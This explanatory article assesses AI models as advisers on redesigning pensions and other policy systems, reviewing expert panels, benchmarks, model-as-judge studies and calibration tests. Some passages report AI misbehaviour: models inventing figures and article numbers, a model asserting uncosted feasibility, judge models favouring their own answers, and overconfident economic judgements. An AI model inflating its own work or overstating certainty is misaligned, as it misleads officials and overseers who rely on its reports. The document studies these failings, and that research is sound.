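# Reliability of AI advice on redesigning complex economic and policy systems

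## Why is it hard to advise on redesigning an economic or policy system?

A language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce text, such as the model behind a chatbot. People ask these models how a country should restructure its pensions, taxes, housing, health care or climate policy. These open-ended system redesign questions are hard because they have no answer key, almost any answer helps some groups and harms others, and people change their behavior when the rules change. Planners and economists were debating these difficulties long before language models existed, and most of what they found applies to any adviser.

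Pensions make a good example. How should a country with an ageing population redesign them? Many countries run at least part of their pension system on a pay-as-you-go basis: this year's workers pay contributions out of their wages, and the scheme passes the money to this year's pensioners. If the scheme has no reserves and no subsidy from other taxes, money in must equal money out:

contribution rate × average wage × workers = average pension × pensioners

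Dividing both sides by the total wage bill gives the rate that workers must pay:

contribution rate = (average pension ÷ average wage) × (pensioners ÷ workers)

Suppose the average pension is half the average wage and there are 40 pensioners for every 100 workers. The contribution rate is then 0.5 × 0.4, or 20% of wages. If the population ages until there are 60 pensioners for every 100 workers, the country must raise the rate to 30% to keep pensions at half of wages. To keep the rate at 20%, it must cut the average pension to a third of the average wage. It can also change who counts as a pensioner, usually by raising the pension age. To restore the old ratio this way, about 14 of the 60 pensioners would have to work instead, leaving 46 pensioners for 114 workers. The country could also combine these changes. For example, a rate of 25% pays for pensions of about 42% of wages. Immigration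 or higher employment would help by adding workers, and a subsidy from general taxation would move part of the cost to taxpayers.

This arithmetic follows from the assumptions, but how people will respond is uncertain. If a 30% contribution drives 5 of every 100 workers into unregistered jobs or out of work, the remaining 95 must support 60 pensioners, and the rate has to rise to 31.6% to pay the same pensions. If 10 leave, it has to rise to 33.3%. Two advisers who agree on all these numbers could still recommend different reforms, because they may disagree about who should bear the cost, and no forecast will settle that. A higher rate takes money from workers, a lower pension takes it from the old, and a later pension age is hardest on people whose health fails early.

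### Contested goals and missing knowledge

The planning scholars Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber called such questions wicked problems, meaning social problems with no definitive formulation, no final test of a solution and no agreement on what counts as success. In *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning* (1973), they argued that a plural society has no undisputed public good and no objective definition of equity, so a social policy cannot be correct or false in the way a sum can. In the pension case, people disagree from the start about what the problem is. One person sees a contribution rate that is too high, another sees poverty among widows, and a third sees employers who will not hire anyone over sixty. Each description already favours a particular reform. There is also no set date for judging the result. A reform that balances the books by 2040 may look much worse in 2060, when people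 who spent years out of work draw their first pensions.

Tame problems, by contrast, have a stable goal and a clear measure of success, even when the technical work is hard. Pérez-Ortiz (2026), in *Position*, a paper on AI and planetary-scale problems, gives the example of turning the turbines in a wind farm to produce as much energy as possible. Many AI methods were built for such problems and assume that the future resembles the data, that cases are independent, and that the model includes everything relevant. In a wicked problem, the goals shift, the intervention alters the system, and nobody can safely learn by trial and error. Pérez-Ortiz also separates problems where values are in dispute from problems where knowledge is lacking, which is useful because the two call for different work. Pension reform involves both difficulties, but it also has a tame core of calculations that an adviser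 still needs to do.

Even if people agreed on goals, an adviser would still lack facts. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that the facts needed to plan an economy are never "given" to a single mind. He granted that a well-chosen panel of experts might have the best scientific knowledge. But a great deal of useful knowledge concerns particular circumstances of time and place, such as an idle machine, a colleague's unused skill or a half-empty ship. Individuals hold this knowledge in scattered and sometimes contradictory pieces. Statistics cannot convey it to a central authority because they lump together things that differ in location and quality, and a decision may depend on those differences. Hayek wanted to leave such decisions to the people who know the circumstances, who could learn what they need to know about everyone else from prices. When tin grows scarce,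 its price rises, and thousands of users economise on it without learning whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for the metal.

A pensions ministry knows the average retirement age and the life expectancy of each age group. It does not know which bricklayer's back will last until 67, which firm would keep its bookkeeper on for two days a week, or which mother will give up her job because the grandparents have to keep working and can't look after her children. A single pension age ignores these differences. A flexible age, with a smaller pension for those who retire early, leaves part of the decision to the people who know their own circumstances. Hayek's argument about local knowledge has limits here. He was answering Oskar Lange's defence of market socialism, so his target was the planning of a whole economy, whereas a pension scheme runs largely on totals that statistics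 record quite well. Market prices also cannot determine what workers owe the retired.

### Why general principles and past data can mislead

An adviser who lacks local knowledge may fall back on general rules, such as removing distortions or setting prices equal to costs. Economists derived many of these rules as conditions for an optimum, a state in which nobody can gain without somebody else losing. Lipsey and Lancaster showed in *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956, reprinted 1973) that when an economy cannot meet one of these conditions, meeting the others is, in general, no longer the best policy. Gradoz illustrates this in *A Note on the Origins of The General Theory of Second Best* (2025) with a chocolate cake. A cook who has forgotten the chocolate would do better to bake something else, or go to a bakery, than to carry on with the rest of the recipe.

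Lancaster's example, which Gradoz reprints, has three sectors: a competitive one, a monopoly that nobody can change, and a regulated monopoly. Under the usual rule, the regulator would set the price at marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit. But because the other monopoly can't be changed, the best regulated price is generally higher than that.

One respectable principle is that contributions alone should pay for pensions, so that workers can see what their money buys. But in a country where a third of the workforce is unregistered and the tax office cannot reach it, raising contributions to 30% makes unregistered work even more attractive. Paying part of the bill from a sales tax might do less harm, even though a sales tax also distorts choices and unregistered workers would pay it without earning a full pension. Whether it does depends on the country's labour market and tax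 administration. The theorem shows only that a rule that is right for an ideal economy can't be presumed right for this one. It doesn't show that the sales tax is better, or that things should be left as they are. Lipsey and Lancaster complained that economists kept forgetting the principle and were then surprised by each new instance of it.

The natural next step is to look at data. An economist can fit a model to past behaviour, feed in alternative policies and compare the results. In 1976 Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, objected to precisely this procedure. The models of the day had the form

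next year's economy = F(this year's economy, policy, θ, random shocks)

where θ (theta) is a set of numbers, estimated from past data, that sum up how people behave: how much of their income they spend, for instance, or how firms set prices. To compare policies, analysts changed the policy and held θ fixed. Lucas pointed out that θ reflects decisions people took in the light of the policies they expected. A new policy rule gives them new expectations and so a new θ, and the old estimate describes people who no longer behave that way.

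The best-known example in the paper is about inflation. Past data may show output rising whenever prices rise faster than usual, because sellers mistake a general price increase for stronger demand for their own goods. If a government makes high inflation permanent to keep output high, sellers come to expect the inflation and stop making the mistake, so the extra output disappears.

Data on saving and retirement from decades when everybody expected a pension of half their wage are a poor guide to behavior in a country that has just cut the promise to a third. Some forty-year-olds will save more, and others will plan to work longer or vote for whoever offers to reverse the cut. Lucas concluded that success at short-term forecasting is no evidence that a model can compare policies. This matters for judging AI systems, because a system might predict next year's pension spending to within a fraction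 of a percent and still be useless for predicting the effects of a new pension formula.

The Lucas critique does not establish how much behaviour will change. Old estimates may work well enough for a small adjustment to a familiar rule, but a redesign is a larger change. Lucas argued that analysts have some hope of forecasting how people will respond to a rule that is announced and understood, such as a published formula tying the pension age to life expectancy. They have no basis for forecasting the response to a series of unexplained decisions, such as surprise cuts in successive budgets.

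Reactions like these can turn an apparent benefit into a harm. Pérez-Ortiz cites estimates that self-driving technology cuts a car's operating emissions by 21% on average. But it also makes travel easier, which raises household mileage by an estimated 2% to 47%. Over the full life cycle, including manufacture and infrastructure, self-driving electric cars may emit about 8% more than electric cars with drivers, an increase that would not show up in measurements of a single car on the road.

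### The pull towards certainty

Despite this much doubt, policy advice often comes as a single number rather than a wide range. The economist Charles Manski uses the term "incredible certitude" for policy conclusions stated more precisely or firmly than the data and assumptions support. *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude* (Manski, 2011) starts from the relation assumptions + data → conclusions. With the data fixed, stronger assumptions lead to stronger but less credible conclusions, which Manski calls the law of decreasing credibility.

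A study by Manski and Daniel Nagin shows how much conclusions can depend on assumptions. They asked whether young offenders in Utah were more likely to reoffend after confinement in a residential facility or after treatment outside one. Without an assumption about how judges choose sentences, they could draw only weak conclusions from the data. When they assumed that judges choose whichever sentence minimises reoffending, the results suggested that confining everyone would increase crime. When they assumed instead that judges confine only the riskier offenders, the same records suggested that confining everyone would reduce crime.

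Published advice seldom lays out its assumptions like that. In March 2010 the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills before the US Congress, predicted that the pending health care legislation would reduce deficits by $138 billion over ten years. Its former director Douglas Holtz-Eakin predicted that the legislation would increase them by $562 billion. The two figures differ by $700 billion, and neither came with a range. Manski found it odd that the Office's letter gave a "broad range" only for the following decade, since the first ten years were uncertain too. Pension reforms play out over half a century, much longer than the two decades the letter covered.

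Manski blames incentives more than ignorance. Journals reward strong findings, and officials want a figure they can use. A colleague told Manski that "the client needs a point", and President Lyndon Johnson is said to have told an economist that ranges are for cattle. A more serious defence of the single number is that legislators are rivals who use information strategically, so better information need not produce better laws. Manski accepts that this is unresolved. But giving a range is at least workable, since British departments must give upper and lower bounds alongside a central estimate when they put legislation to Parliament. In the pension example, giving a range takes one extra line stating that the rate needed to keep pensions at half of wages lies between 30% and 33% if up to a tenth of workers drop out.

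### How a language model arrives at its answer

A pension economist usually reaches a view by studying schemes and their results. A language model instead learns to give advice in two stages. In the first, developers have it predict the next word or fragment of a word in enormous quantities of text. After each prediction, an automatic procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the word that came next more probable. After training on a large share of everything people have published, the model can continue a passage on pension reform much as an informed writer would. Its predictions at this stage are judged only against the text, so advice that many people have written down tends to influence the model more than a rare evaluation of what happened when a country followed it.

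Post-training comes next and shapes how the model answers, including its tone, caution and willingness to take sides. Developers supply examples of good answers, have people or other models compare pairs of answers, and train the model towards the preferred ones. Where a program can check the result, as with a sum or a piece of code, developers can reward correct answers directly. Some also train models to follow written principles. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, note that these principles rely on open-ended words such as "biased" and "legitimate", which someone or something has to interpret.

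Neither stage tests a proposed pension reform against its results, and it is hard to see how one could, because the results take decades and there is no identical country without the reform to compare against. The person or model comparing two answers can judge only how they read now, and a confident, well-organised answer may read better than a hesitant one regardless of its merits.

The advice can still be useful. The training text includes evaluations of past reforms, and a model with the right tools can look up newer ones and do its arithmetic in code. But this evidence is second-hand and comes from periods when other rules were in force, which is the situation Lucas described. A large volume of training text does not answer Hayek's objection either, because much local knowledge is never written down. Users can describe their own circumstances, which may supply most of the missing information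 for a question about one household's retirement, but a national redesign involves millions of households.

### What would count as reliable advice

"Is the advice right?" is too blunt a question for a wicked problem. Six narrower standards allow a fairer test.

| Standard | What it requires | In the pension example |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | Claims about the present and past are true, and the sums are correct | The rate goes from 20% to 30%, and the answer describes the country's current rules correctly |
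| Accurate forecasts | Predicted effects match what later happens | How many people work longer after the pension age rises |
| Calibration | Stated confidence, the number a model or person gives for how sure they are, matches how often the answers prove right | About eight in ten of the forecasts made with 80% confidence come true |
| Consistency | Irrelevant changes in the question leave the answer alone | Rewording the question does not turn a higher pension age into a lower one |
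| Range of options | The answer covers the serious alternatives | Contributions, benefits, pension age, employment and tax finance all appear |
| Openness about value judgements | The reader can see where evidence stops and a choice about who gains or loses begins | The answer explains what it means by a "fair" pension |

Advice can meet some of these standards and fail others. For example, a model that recommends the same bad reform every time is consistent. Factual accuracy, forecasts and calibration can only be judged against facts, so they apply to the parts of an answer that events can prove right or wrong, such as "Workers will retire a year later on average." If Rittel and Webber are right, events can't prove or disprove "This is the best reform", so nobody can check whether a model's 85% confidence in that claim is justified.

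Openness about values is the easiest standard to overlook, because ordinary words such as "fair" can contain value judgements. Suppose a minister asks for a fair way to handle a rise from 40 to 60 pensioners per 100 workers. If fairness means that workers pay no larger a share of their wages than their parents did, the contribution rate stays at 20% and pensions fall from half of wages to a third. If it means that pensions stay at half of wages, the rate rises to 30%. If it means that the average pension keeps its old ratio to workers' wages after contributions (50:80), the rate rises to about 27% and pensions fall to about 45% of wages. A model that gives a single figure without disclosing which meaning it used makes a political choice for the minister.

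Gur-Arieh and colleagues call this ambiguity collapse, which happens when a model settles on one of a term's several legitimate meanings without the debate through which people normally choose between them. Human advisers do this too, but they argue that a model does it at great scale, that people tend to treat its polished reply as the final answer, and that it offers no procedure for appeal. Their paper is conceptual and uses illustrative examples, so it does not establish how often the harm occurs. They also accept that a model must often pick one meaning to be useful. In answering the pension question, the model could state which meaning it picked in one sentence.

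Critics often fault AI advice for overconfidence, but the word covers three different things, and evidence about one is not evidence about the others.

A model that assigns a 95% probability to the claim that a pension age of 68 will keep the contribution rate below 22% is overconfident if far fewer than 95% of the claims it makes with that certainty come true. High certainty is justified when the evidence supports it, so a model should be almost certain that 0.5 × 0.6 is 0.3.

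A firm verdict is an overall recommendation for one option, rather than a list of considerations. A model can give a verdict such as "raise the pension age" while estimating only a 60% chance of success. Ministers have to decide, and an adviser who never recommends an option does not help them do so. A verdict becomes a problem when the evidence does not favour that option over its rivals, or when it rests on an unstated value judgement.

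A narrow range of options is the hardest of the three to notice, because readers cannot easily tell what an answer has left out. A model might answer the pension question a hundred times in tentative language, recommend nothing, and still mention only the pension age and private saving every time. Someone who checked its probabilities, or checked its verdicts for bias, would find nothing wrong. Telling the model to sound less certain would not add tax finance or part-time retirement to its answers.

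## How do experts rate the policy recommendations that models write?

A pension reform can take thirty years to show results, so researchers evaluate models by having people read and rate their recommendations. Experts mostly rate them well, finding them clear and relevant. In a study of Chinese social security, experts preferred one model's proposals to those of the human researchers who had done the underlying work, but they also thought the model's proposals would be expensive, risky and hard to carry out. The experts formed both opinions by reading proposals that nobody had tried, and such opinions depend on who the readers are and what they compare the proposals with.

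### Two expert panels

The Chinese study comes closest to testing advice on system redesign. Ke, Zhou and Zhao (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Become Policy Refinement Partners?*, began with the 61 papers that the journal *Chinese Social Security Review* published in 2024. They excluded papers that lacked new empirical findings or had thin recommendations, then drew ten of the remaining 28 at random while keeping the topics varied. The ten covered pensions, medical insurance, care for older people, support for families with children, and insurance for delivery riders.

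Ke and colleagues removed the closing recommendations from each paper, gave the rest to two models and asked them for actionable proposals. The models were GPT-4o, from the American company OpenAI, and DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and neither could search the internet. Three experts then read each paper without its closing recommendations and ranked three unlabelled sets of recommendations, the paper's own and one from each model.

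DeepSeek-R1 came first on nine of the ten papers. The human authors came second overall and beat it once, on families who care for disabled older relatives. GPT-4o came last nine times. It escaped last place only on a paper about multi-pillar pensions, which combine several kinds of pension such as a state scheme and private saving. There the human authors came last. The experts also wrote comments, which Ke and colleagues sorted into labels and counted:

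| Who wrote the proposals | Main strengths | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Systematic design across departments, new ideas, specific measures, numerical targets | High cost, resistance to implementation, poor control of risk |
| Human researchers | Fairly even across the board, including cost and risk | Fewer numerical targets |
| GPT-4o | Some quick effects | Vague wording, few policy instruments, hard for local offices to carry out |

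The proposals for delivery riders show what the experts were rating. The human authors suggested that low earners join the residents' insurance scheme and higher earners the employees' scheme. DeepSeek-R1 suggested a reduced pension contribution for riders earning under 60% of the local average wage, fines for platforms of two to three times the contributions they evade, a 5% pension bonus after ten consecutive years of contributions, and a three-stage timetable. It also wrote a feasibility assessment, with the cost described as controllable and little social resistance expected, but across the ten papers the experts found its proposals weakest on cost and resistance.

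The assessment was based on the idea that lower contributions would attract enough new members to make up the lost revenue. If a reform halves what a low-paid rider contributes, the scheme has to enrol two riders to collect what it used to collect from one. Enrolment might rise that much, but nobody in the study had to work out whether it would. Experts gave DeepSeek-R1 credit for clear numbers, but a 5% bonus is just as clear when nobody has costed it. A panel that rewards numerical targets can therefore reward what Manski calls incredible certitude.

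GPT-4o's faults were easier to spot. It recommended wider subsidies and more care workers for disabled older people, but did not identify a source of funding for the subsidies or address the existing shortage of three million workers.

The study's design makes the ranking hard to interpret. Ke and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 condense the human text into bullet points so that the experts would not recognise it by its long paragraphs, and a separate group of experts checked that the meaning was preserved. However, DeepSeek-R1 was itself being ranked against the human text, and the condensed version may have lost explanations that made the human proposals convincing. Ke and colleagues also attribute DeepSeek-R1's lead over GPT-4o partly to training that suits Chinese conditions, but the same gap could arise because DeepSeek-R1 works through a problem at length before answering and GPT-4o does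 not.

The third feature matters most for system redesign. Both models received a finished diagnosis, with data and analysis, and only had to write the recommendations. In a wicked problem, much of the disagreement is about the diagnosis, so a model could win every comparison without showing that it can work out what is wrong with a pension system.

The other panel judged narrower questions. *Report-based Recommendations for Policy Making and Agency Operations* (Edwards, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) introduces PubRec-Bench, a dataset built from 110 British and American reports on care homes, foster care and adoption, and serious incidents involving children. These reports describe what went wrong or right and then recommend changes. Two people read each report and extracted 493 recommendations in all, with the evidence behind each. The team gave this evidence to GPT-4o, Cohere's Command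 R+ and a small version of Meta's Llama 3, and asked each model to write the recommendation. All three models date from 2024, and newer ones have long surpassed them.

Five people with experience of government policymaking then rated a random sample of 240 recommendations, all by GPT-4o, on a scale from 1 to 3. When GPT-4o worked from instructions alone, its recommendations averaged 2.89 to 2.97 for coherence, 2.79 to 2.86 for relevance to the evidence, and 2.46 to 2.55 for agreement with the human-written recommendation, depending on the set of reports. Adding a worked example to the instructions made the scores slightly worse, perhaps because the reports differ so much.

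The experts also judged, yes or no, whether each recommendation was actionable, meaning that an agency could put it into practice as part of a policy. They said yes to about 60%, even though almost all of the recommendations made sense. It is hard to tell whether 60% is a good result, because the experts did not judge the human-written recommendations this way, and a committee writing after a serious incident may also make many recommendations that nobody can act on. The experts also did not rate whether a particular institution could feasibly carry out the recommendations, which Edwards and colleagues leave to future work.

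### Does the advice match the evidence?

A recommendation can be relevant to a report and still misstate its findings, so Edwards and colleagues are generous in taking the high relevance scores as a sign that GPT-4o invented little. RAND, an American policy research organisation, separately tested how well AI systems understand reports in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports* (Abdurahaman, Puri and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wrote claims about published policy reports and had AI systems classify how well the report supported each one, using six categories instead of true and false. The category names below come from *The Mirage of Grounded AI*, a ChatGPT-5.5 summary of the RAND report in the newsletter Pascal's Chatbot Q&As. The examples assume an imaginary report which found that, after the pension age rose, men worked eight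 months longer on average and women showed no statistically significant change.

| Category | Meaning | Example of a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly true | The report states it | Men worked eight months longer on average |
| True by inference | It follows from what the report states | Men's average working life grew by less than a year |
| Partly true | Some of it is right | Men and women both worked significantly longer |
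| Divergent positions | The report records disagreement | The pension age should rise again (unions and employers differ) |
| Contradicted | The report states the opposite | Men retired earlier after the reform |
| Unsupported | The report does not address it | The reform reduced poverty among widows |

According to RAND, the systems chose the right category for 48% to 54% of the claims. Accuracy rose to between 75% and 80% when the researchers merged the categories into true and false, according to the newsletter. Random guessing would score about 17% with six equally common categories and 50% with two, so the systems did far better than chance on the six-category version. When they chose the wrong category, they usually got the general direction right but misjudged the strength of the support.

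In one such mistake described in the newsletter, the system marked a claim about teachers' stress as true, while the expert marked it as partly true. The claim was that several outcomes had increased by a statistically significant amount, but the report did not find this for one of them, difficulty coping. An adviser who made the same mistake with a pension study would present a mixed finding as a firm one while citing a real study.

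The way a system received the report made little difference. According to the newsletter, a setup that retrieved relevant passages scored 48%, one that also used a map of how the concepts in the documents are connected scored 54%, and one that fed long documents straight to the model scored 53%. The newsletter also reports that the test covered 240 claims, only 17 of them difficult, from 14 reports, and that RAND did not measure how often two experts would pick the same category for the same claim. Experts may therefore also disagree on some of the claims the systems got wrong. RAND describes the systems as baseline configurations and recommends trying newer reasoning models.

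A larger test had a similar result. Matthew DeVerna and colleagues had 15 models predict which of six ratings the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact gave each of more than 6,000 claims. According to Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, leading models did poorly even when they could reason at length and search the web.

Models also make errors when they turn research into advice. *Sci2Pol* (Wu, Furnas and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on Sci2Pol-Bench, a set of 18 tasks built from two existing datasets and 85 scientific papers whose authors had also published a short brief for policymakers. When writing briefs, the models repeatedly left out key findings and methods, invented numbers or causal claims, used language too technical or wordy for officials, and made vague recommendations with little support in the paper.

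Models' knowledge of existing policy is also patchy. *PolicyLLM* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models of the GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 generation on about 21,000 questions about Chinese and American policy. The models scored between 42% and 62% on recalling dates, provisions, terms and responsible bodies, and between 66% and 80% on applying a policy to a case. The higher scores don't show that models apply policy better than they recall it, because the application questions include open answers that can earn partial credit and the recall questions do not. Even when a model's application of a rule looks sensible, officials should check that the rule exists in that form.

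### A human document as the answer key

Many of these tests score a model's text by comparing it with human-written text. This works when the human text is the best available answer, but in policy it may not be. In one PubRec-Bench case, the reviewers of a child protection incident wrote that a family diagram would have helped staff understand the relationships involved, but the human recommendation was to produce a seven-minute briefing on gut feelings and professional curiosity. A model that recommended family diagrams would follow the evidence more closely but lose marks for differing from the human text. GPT-4o scored lower for agreement with the human text than for relevance to the evidence, and Edwards and colleagues suggest that such differences can be useful to practitioners.

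The problem is greater when the human document is political. In *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, Lucau and Voicu (2026) used 15 proposals from the Romanian Senate, each with an official memorandum explaining the reasons for it. They gave six models the text of each proposed change and asked each model five times to write the most likely memorandum, which produced 450 texts. A model, rather than a human panel, then scored each text from 1 to 5 for overall closeness to the official memorandum.

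Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-chat and GPT-5-mini all averaged about 4.6, and three versions of Llama averaged between 3.75 and 4.0. Scores were highest for proposals that put European Union directives into national law or amended procedures, where the reasons follow a familiar template. They were lowest for unusual political projects, such as reserving money for a particular religious institution. For those, the models produced plausible reasons with no basis in the actual case. Hayek's point about local knowledge applies here too, because the reason for such a bill may lie in a negotiation that nobody wrote down. A model without that information can still fluently cite heritage and social cohesion as reasons.

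Claude Haiku 4.5 also scored higher for covering the official arguments (4.45) than for getting the facts right (4.09). Its errors included made-up article numbers and wrong dates. References to works that do not exist have similarly appeared in official documents.

Even a perfect score on this test would be little evidence that a model gives good advice. A memorandum of this kind justifies a bill that somebody has already decided to propose. If a bill cut pensions and its memorandum did not mention poverty, a model that warned about poverty would depart from the official text and could lose marks. Lucau and Voicu measured how well models can reconstruct a government's stated case. That skill is useful to a parliamentary assistant drafting a memorandum, but much less useful to a legislator deciding how to vote.

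The reference answers used to score models are sometimes partly written by a model. Twenty of the 85 briefs in Sci2Pol-Bench had no separate section on the policy problem, so Wu and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 model write one from the paper and the rest of the brief. They also used o3 to revise 639 policy documents into the style of expert briefs, and trained three smaller models on the revised documents. One of these, with 27 billion parameters, then outscored GPT-4o and the far larger DeepSeek-V3 on the benchmark. Some of that gain probably comes from getting better at selecting what officials need, and some may come from learning the style that the benchmark rewards.

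An answer key can also be wrong. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) audited nine public benchmarks in which models apply a written policy to a case, a much simpler task than designing a policy. The audit found cases where a benchmark rejected an answer that the policy supported or accepted an incomplete one. Rescoring the same answers with corrected keys changed the measured differences between models. A benchmark for pension reform needs even more careful checking, because no written rule settles which answer is right.

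### Models as judges

Expert time is expensive, so researchers often have another model score the text instead, using a scale and usually a reference answer. Bao and colleagues used four models to grade open answers, and all four were also among the 11 models being tested.

That arrangement is risky because models tend to score their own work generously. Edwards and colleagues saw this in two of their three judges, GPT-4o and Command R+. None of the automatic measures they tried had a correlation above 0.5 with the experts' ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Two simpler measures, one of which only checks for shared sequences of words, correlated better with the experts' ratings than Command R+ and Llama 3 did.

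Newer judges have shown the same bias. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), medical specialists compared pairs of answers to doctors' questions, and leading models then judged the same pairs. The models generally agreed with the specialists about which system was best, but they ranked the others differently and exaggerated the gaps between them. GPT-5.5 favoured its own answers so strongly that its ranking correlated negatively with the specialists' (−0.2).

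The judge in the Romanian study was also lenient and may have favored longer texts. It never gave a score below 3, and it gave one of the Llama models exactly 4 for its coverage of the arguments in 97% of cases. Longer texts tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.56), and the three leading models wrote about twice as much as the Llama models or more. The judge may have been rewarding length itself or the extra arguments that a longer text can hold, and the data cannot separate the two. When Lucau and Voicu measured similarity in meaning with a different automatic method, GPT-5-chat came first and GPT-5-mini last, although the judge had given them the same score.

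There is also good evidence in favour of using models as judges. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 research ideas on six qualities without knowing which system had produced them. The experts' scores correlated with each other at 0.57 on average, and GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.59, so the model's scores predicted an expert's opinion about as well as another expert's scores did. On ten pairs of research reports in *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), GPT-5.5 matched an individual expert's preference 68% of the time, while two experts matched each other 58% of the time. A separate RAND project found that its best automatic grader did as well as a small group of non-experts at a tiny fraction of the cost.

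These results justify using a strong model to sort through hundreds of drafts, as long as it does not grade its own. They give weaker support for using one to decide whether a reform is sound, because soundness was the only quality on which GPT-6 Astra agreed with the experts less than they agreed with one another. The experts also agreed with one another least on soundness. And if experts and models are both impressed by timetables and precise targets, they will agree in overrating a bad plan that includes them.

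### Small panels and real disagreements

Agreement of 58% between experts is only slightly better than the 50% expected by chance. Edwards and colleagues also found low agreement among their raters. When raters disagree this much, a panel needs many raters or many texts to produce a meaningful average, and most panels have few of either.

The Chinese ranking is small, but luck is a poor explanation for DeepSeek-R1's lead. If the experts had ranked the three sets at random, DeepSeek-R1 would have come first on nine or more of the ten papers about once in 2,800 attempts. However, the same three experts ranked the sets for all ten papers, so the result may reflect their own preferences. An official who has to find the money, or a rider who has to pay the contributions, might have put the cheaper human proposals first. Rankings from different kinds of reader might settle this in a way that more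 papers would not.

Disagreement can also come from the task itself. Yang and Zhu (2026), in *Evaluative Misalignment in LLM-Supported Policy Analysis*, describe two cases from their own work, one on sorting qualitative material into themes and one on summarising policy. In both, human evaluators could disagree with each other, and outputs that scored well could still depart from the reasoning that the task required. The cases are illustrative and don't show how common this is, but there is a clear reason to expect it in system redesign, where experts can disagree about what is fair. Suppose three experts compare a plan that holds the pension contribution rate at 20% with one that holds pensions at half of wages. If two of them care most about young workers, the first plan will rank higher. The average rank then measures how many panel members hold each view about fairness, although it could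 be mistaken for a measure of quality.

Ke and colleagues asked experts to explain their rankings, which makes such differences easier to find. It would also help if experts rated separately whether a plan would achieve its stated goal and whether they share that goal.

### High ratings for advice that would fail

Suppose a model advises the country from the pension example to raise its contribution rate from 20% to 30%, one percentage point a year, with the tax office collecting the money and a public report every spring. This advice would do well on every PubRec-Bench criterion because it is fluent and coherent, it addresses the ageing population described in the evidence, and a ministry could start on it right away. But if the higher rate drives a tenth of workers into unregistered jobs, 30% will no longer pay for pensions at half of wages, and readers couldn't tell that from the wording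 of the advice.

An expert on labour markets might foresee this, and the Chinese panel's remarks about cost and resistance show that experts consider such things when they are free to comment. But experts can be wrong when they predict that a reform will meet heavy resistance. Their ratings are more dependable for faults in the text itself, such as a subsidy with no source of money or a claim that the cited study does not support.

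The evidence is also dated, because the two expert panels on policy recommendations judged models released between the spring of 2024 and January 2025. The models available in late 2026 are much stronger and probably write more specific and better-informed proposals. That would raise their scores on the same questions, but higher scores would not show whether the reforms would work.

Some of the experts' objections could be checked against real outcomes. In the provinces of Zhejiang and Guangdong, delivery riders can already join work injury insurance without joining the rest of the social insurance system, and DeepSeek-R1 proposed extending this scheme to the whole country. Records from the two provinces could show how many riders joined, what the scheme cost and how the platforms responded, although a national scheme might work out differently.

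## Do models know when their economic judgements may be wrong?

Since experts can't tell from reading a reform proposal whether it would work, it would help if the model that wrote it could identify where it might be wrong. A minister could then rely on the claims the model was sure of and have economists check the others. Models can do this only to a limited extent. Most state more confidence in their economic judgements than their answers justify, especially on questions that divide economists, as many questions about redesigning a pension system do. Some models do report higher confidence in their better answers, though, and economists also misjudge how confident they should be.

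### Fifteen models and a panel of economists

The most direct evidence comes from polls of leading economists that the Clark Center, a research centre at the University of Chicago, has run since 2011. In *Silicon Experts*, Gürdal and Torul (2026) put 885 propositions from these polls to 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek, and compared the answers with 45,983 responses from 179 economists.

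The propositions are narrower than a question about how to redesign pensions. A typical poll on the Clark Center's *US Economic Experts Panel* page, though too recent for the study, concerns Social Security, America's state pension. One proposition is that raising the full retirement age automatically with life expectancy would substantially improve the programme's long-term finances. An economist could accept that claim about the reform's effect and still oppose the reform as unfair. Another proposition is that linking initial benefits to prices instead of wages would improve the programme's finances "without undermining its social insurance function". Economists who agree on the arithmetic could still disagree about this proposition, because they may have different ideas of what that function is.

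Gürdal and Torul gave every model the same prompt, which told it to act as an expert academic economist, choose one of five answers from "Strongly Agree" to "Strongly Disagree", explain the choice in one or two sentences and rate its confidence from 1 to 10. They counted an answer as correct if it matched the modal expert vote, the answer that the responding economists chose most often.

Exact matches with the modal vote ranged from 45.2% for xAI's Grok 4.1 to 64.6% for Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash. Random guessing would score 20%, and the economists themselves matched the modal vote 52.4% of the time. Most of the models' misses were small. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 was within one step of the modal vote on 96.6% of the propositions, although one step can be the difference between agreeing and being uncertain.

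The models rarely used the strongest wording. "Strongly Agree" made up 0.1% of their answers and 13.1% of the economists', while plain "Agree" made up 59.9% and 33.3%. Yet the models' average confidence was higher, at 7.47 out of 10 against 5.78 for the economists, so the wording of their verdicts makes them seem more cautious than their confidence scores suggest.

The models' errors follow expert disagreement more than the date of the question. The models matched the vote less often on recent propositions, as they might if they were repeating old debates from their training text. But this trend shrank by about 74% and was no longer statistically significant once Gürdal and Torul took into account how much the economists disagreed. A separate test of whether two older models relied on memory had mixed results. Gemini 1.5 Pro made larger errors on propositions published just after its training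 data ended, but Claude 3 Haiku did not.

The statistical model that includes disagreement among experts accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in errors, so disagreement leaves most of it unexplained. Some of the link between disagreement and errors is also arithmetic. Suppose 40% of a panel agree that a country should raise its pension age, 35% are uncertain and 25% disagree. An economist picked at random from that panel has a 40% chance of matching the modal vote, so an AI model that matches it 40% of the time on such questions is doing as well as a typical panel member. The AI model would be overconfident if it were 80% confident of a match.

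### Measuring the gap

To compare confidence with results, Gürdal and Torul treated a rating of 7 out of 10 as a 70% chance of being correct. They then used three measures, all of which are zero for a perfect adviser:

overconfidence index = average confidence − share of answers that are correct

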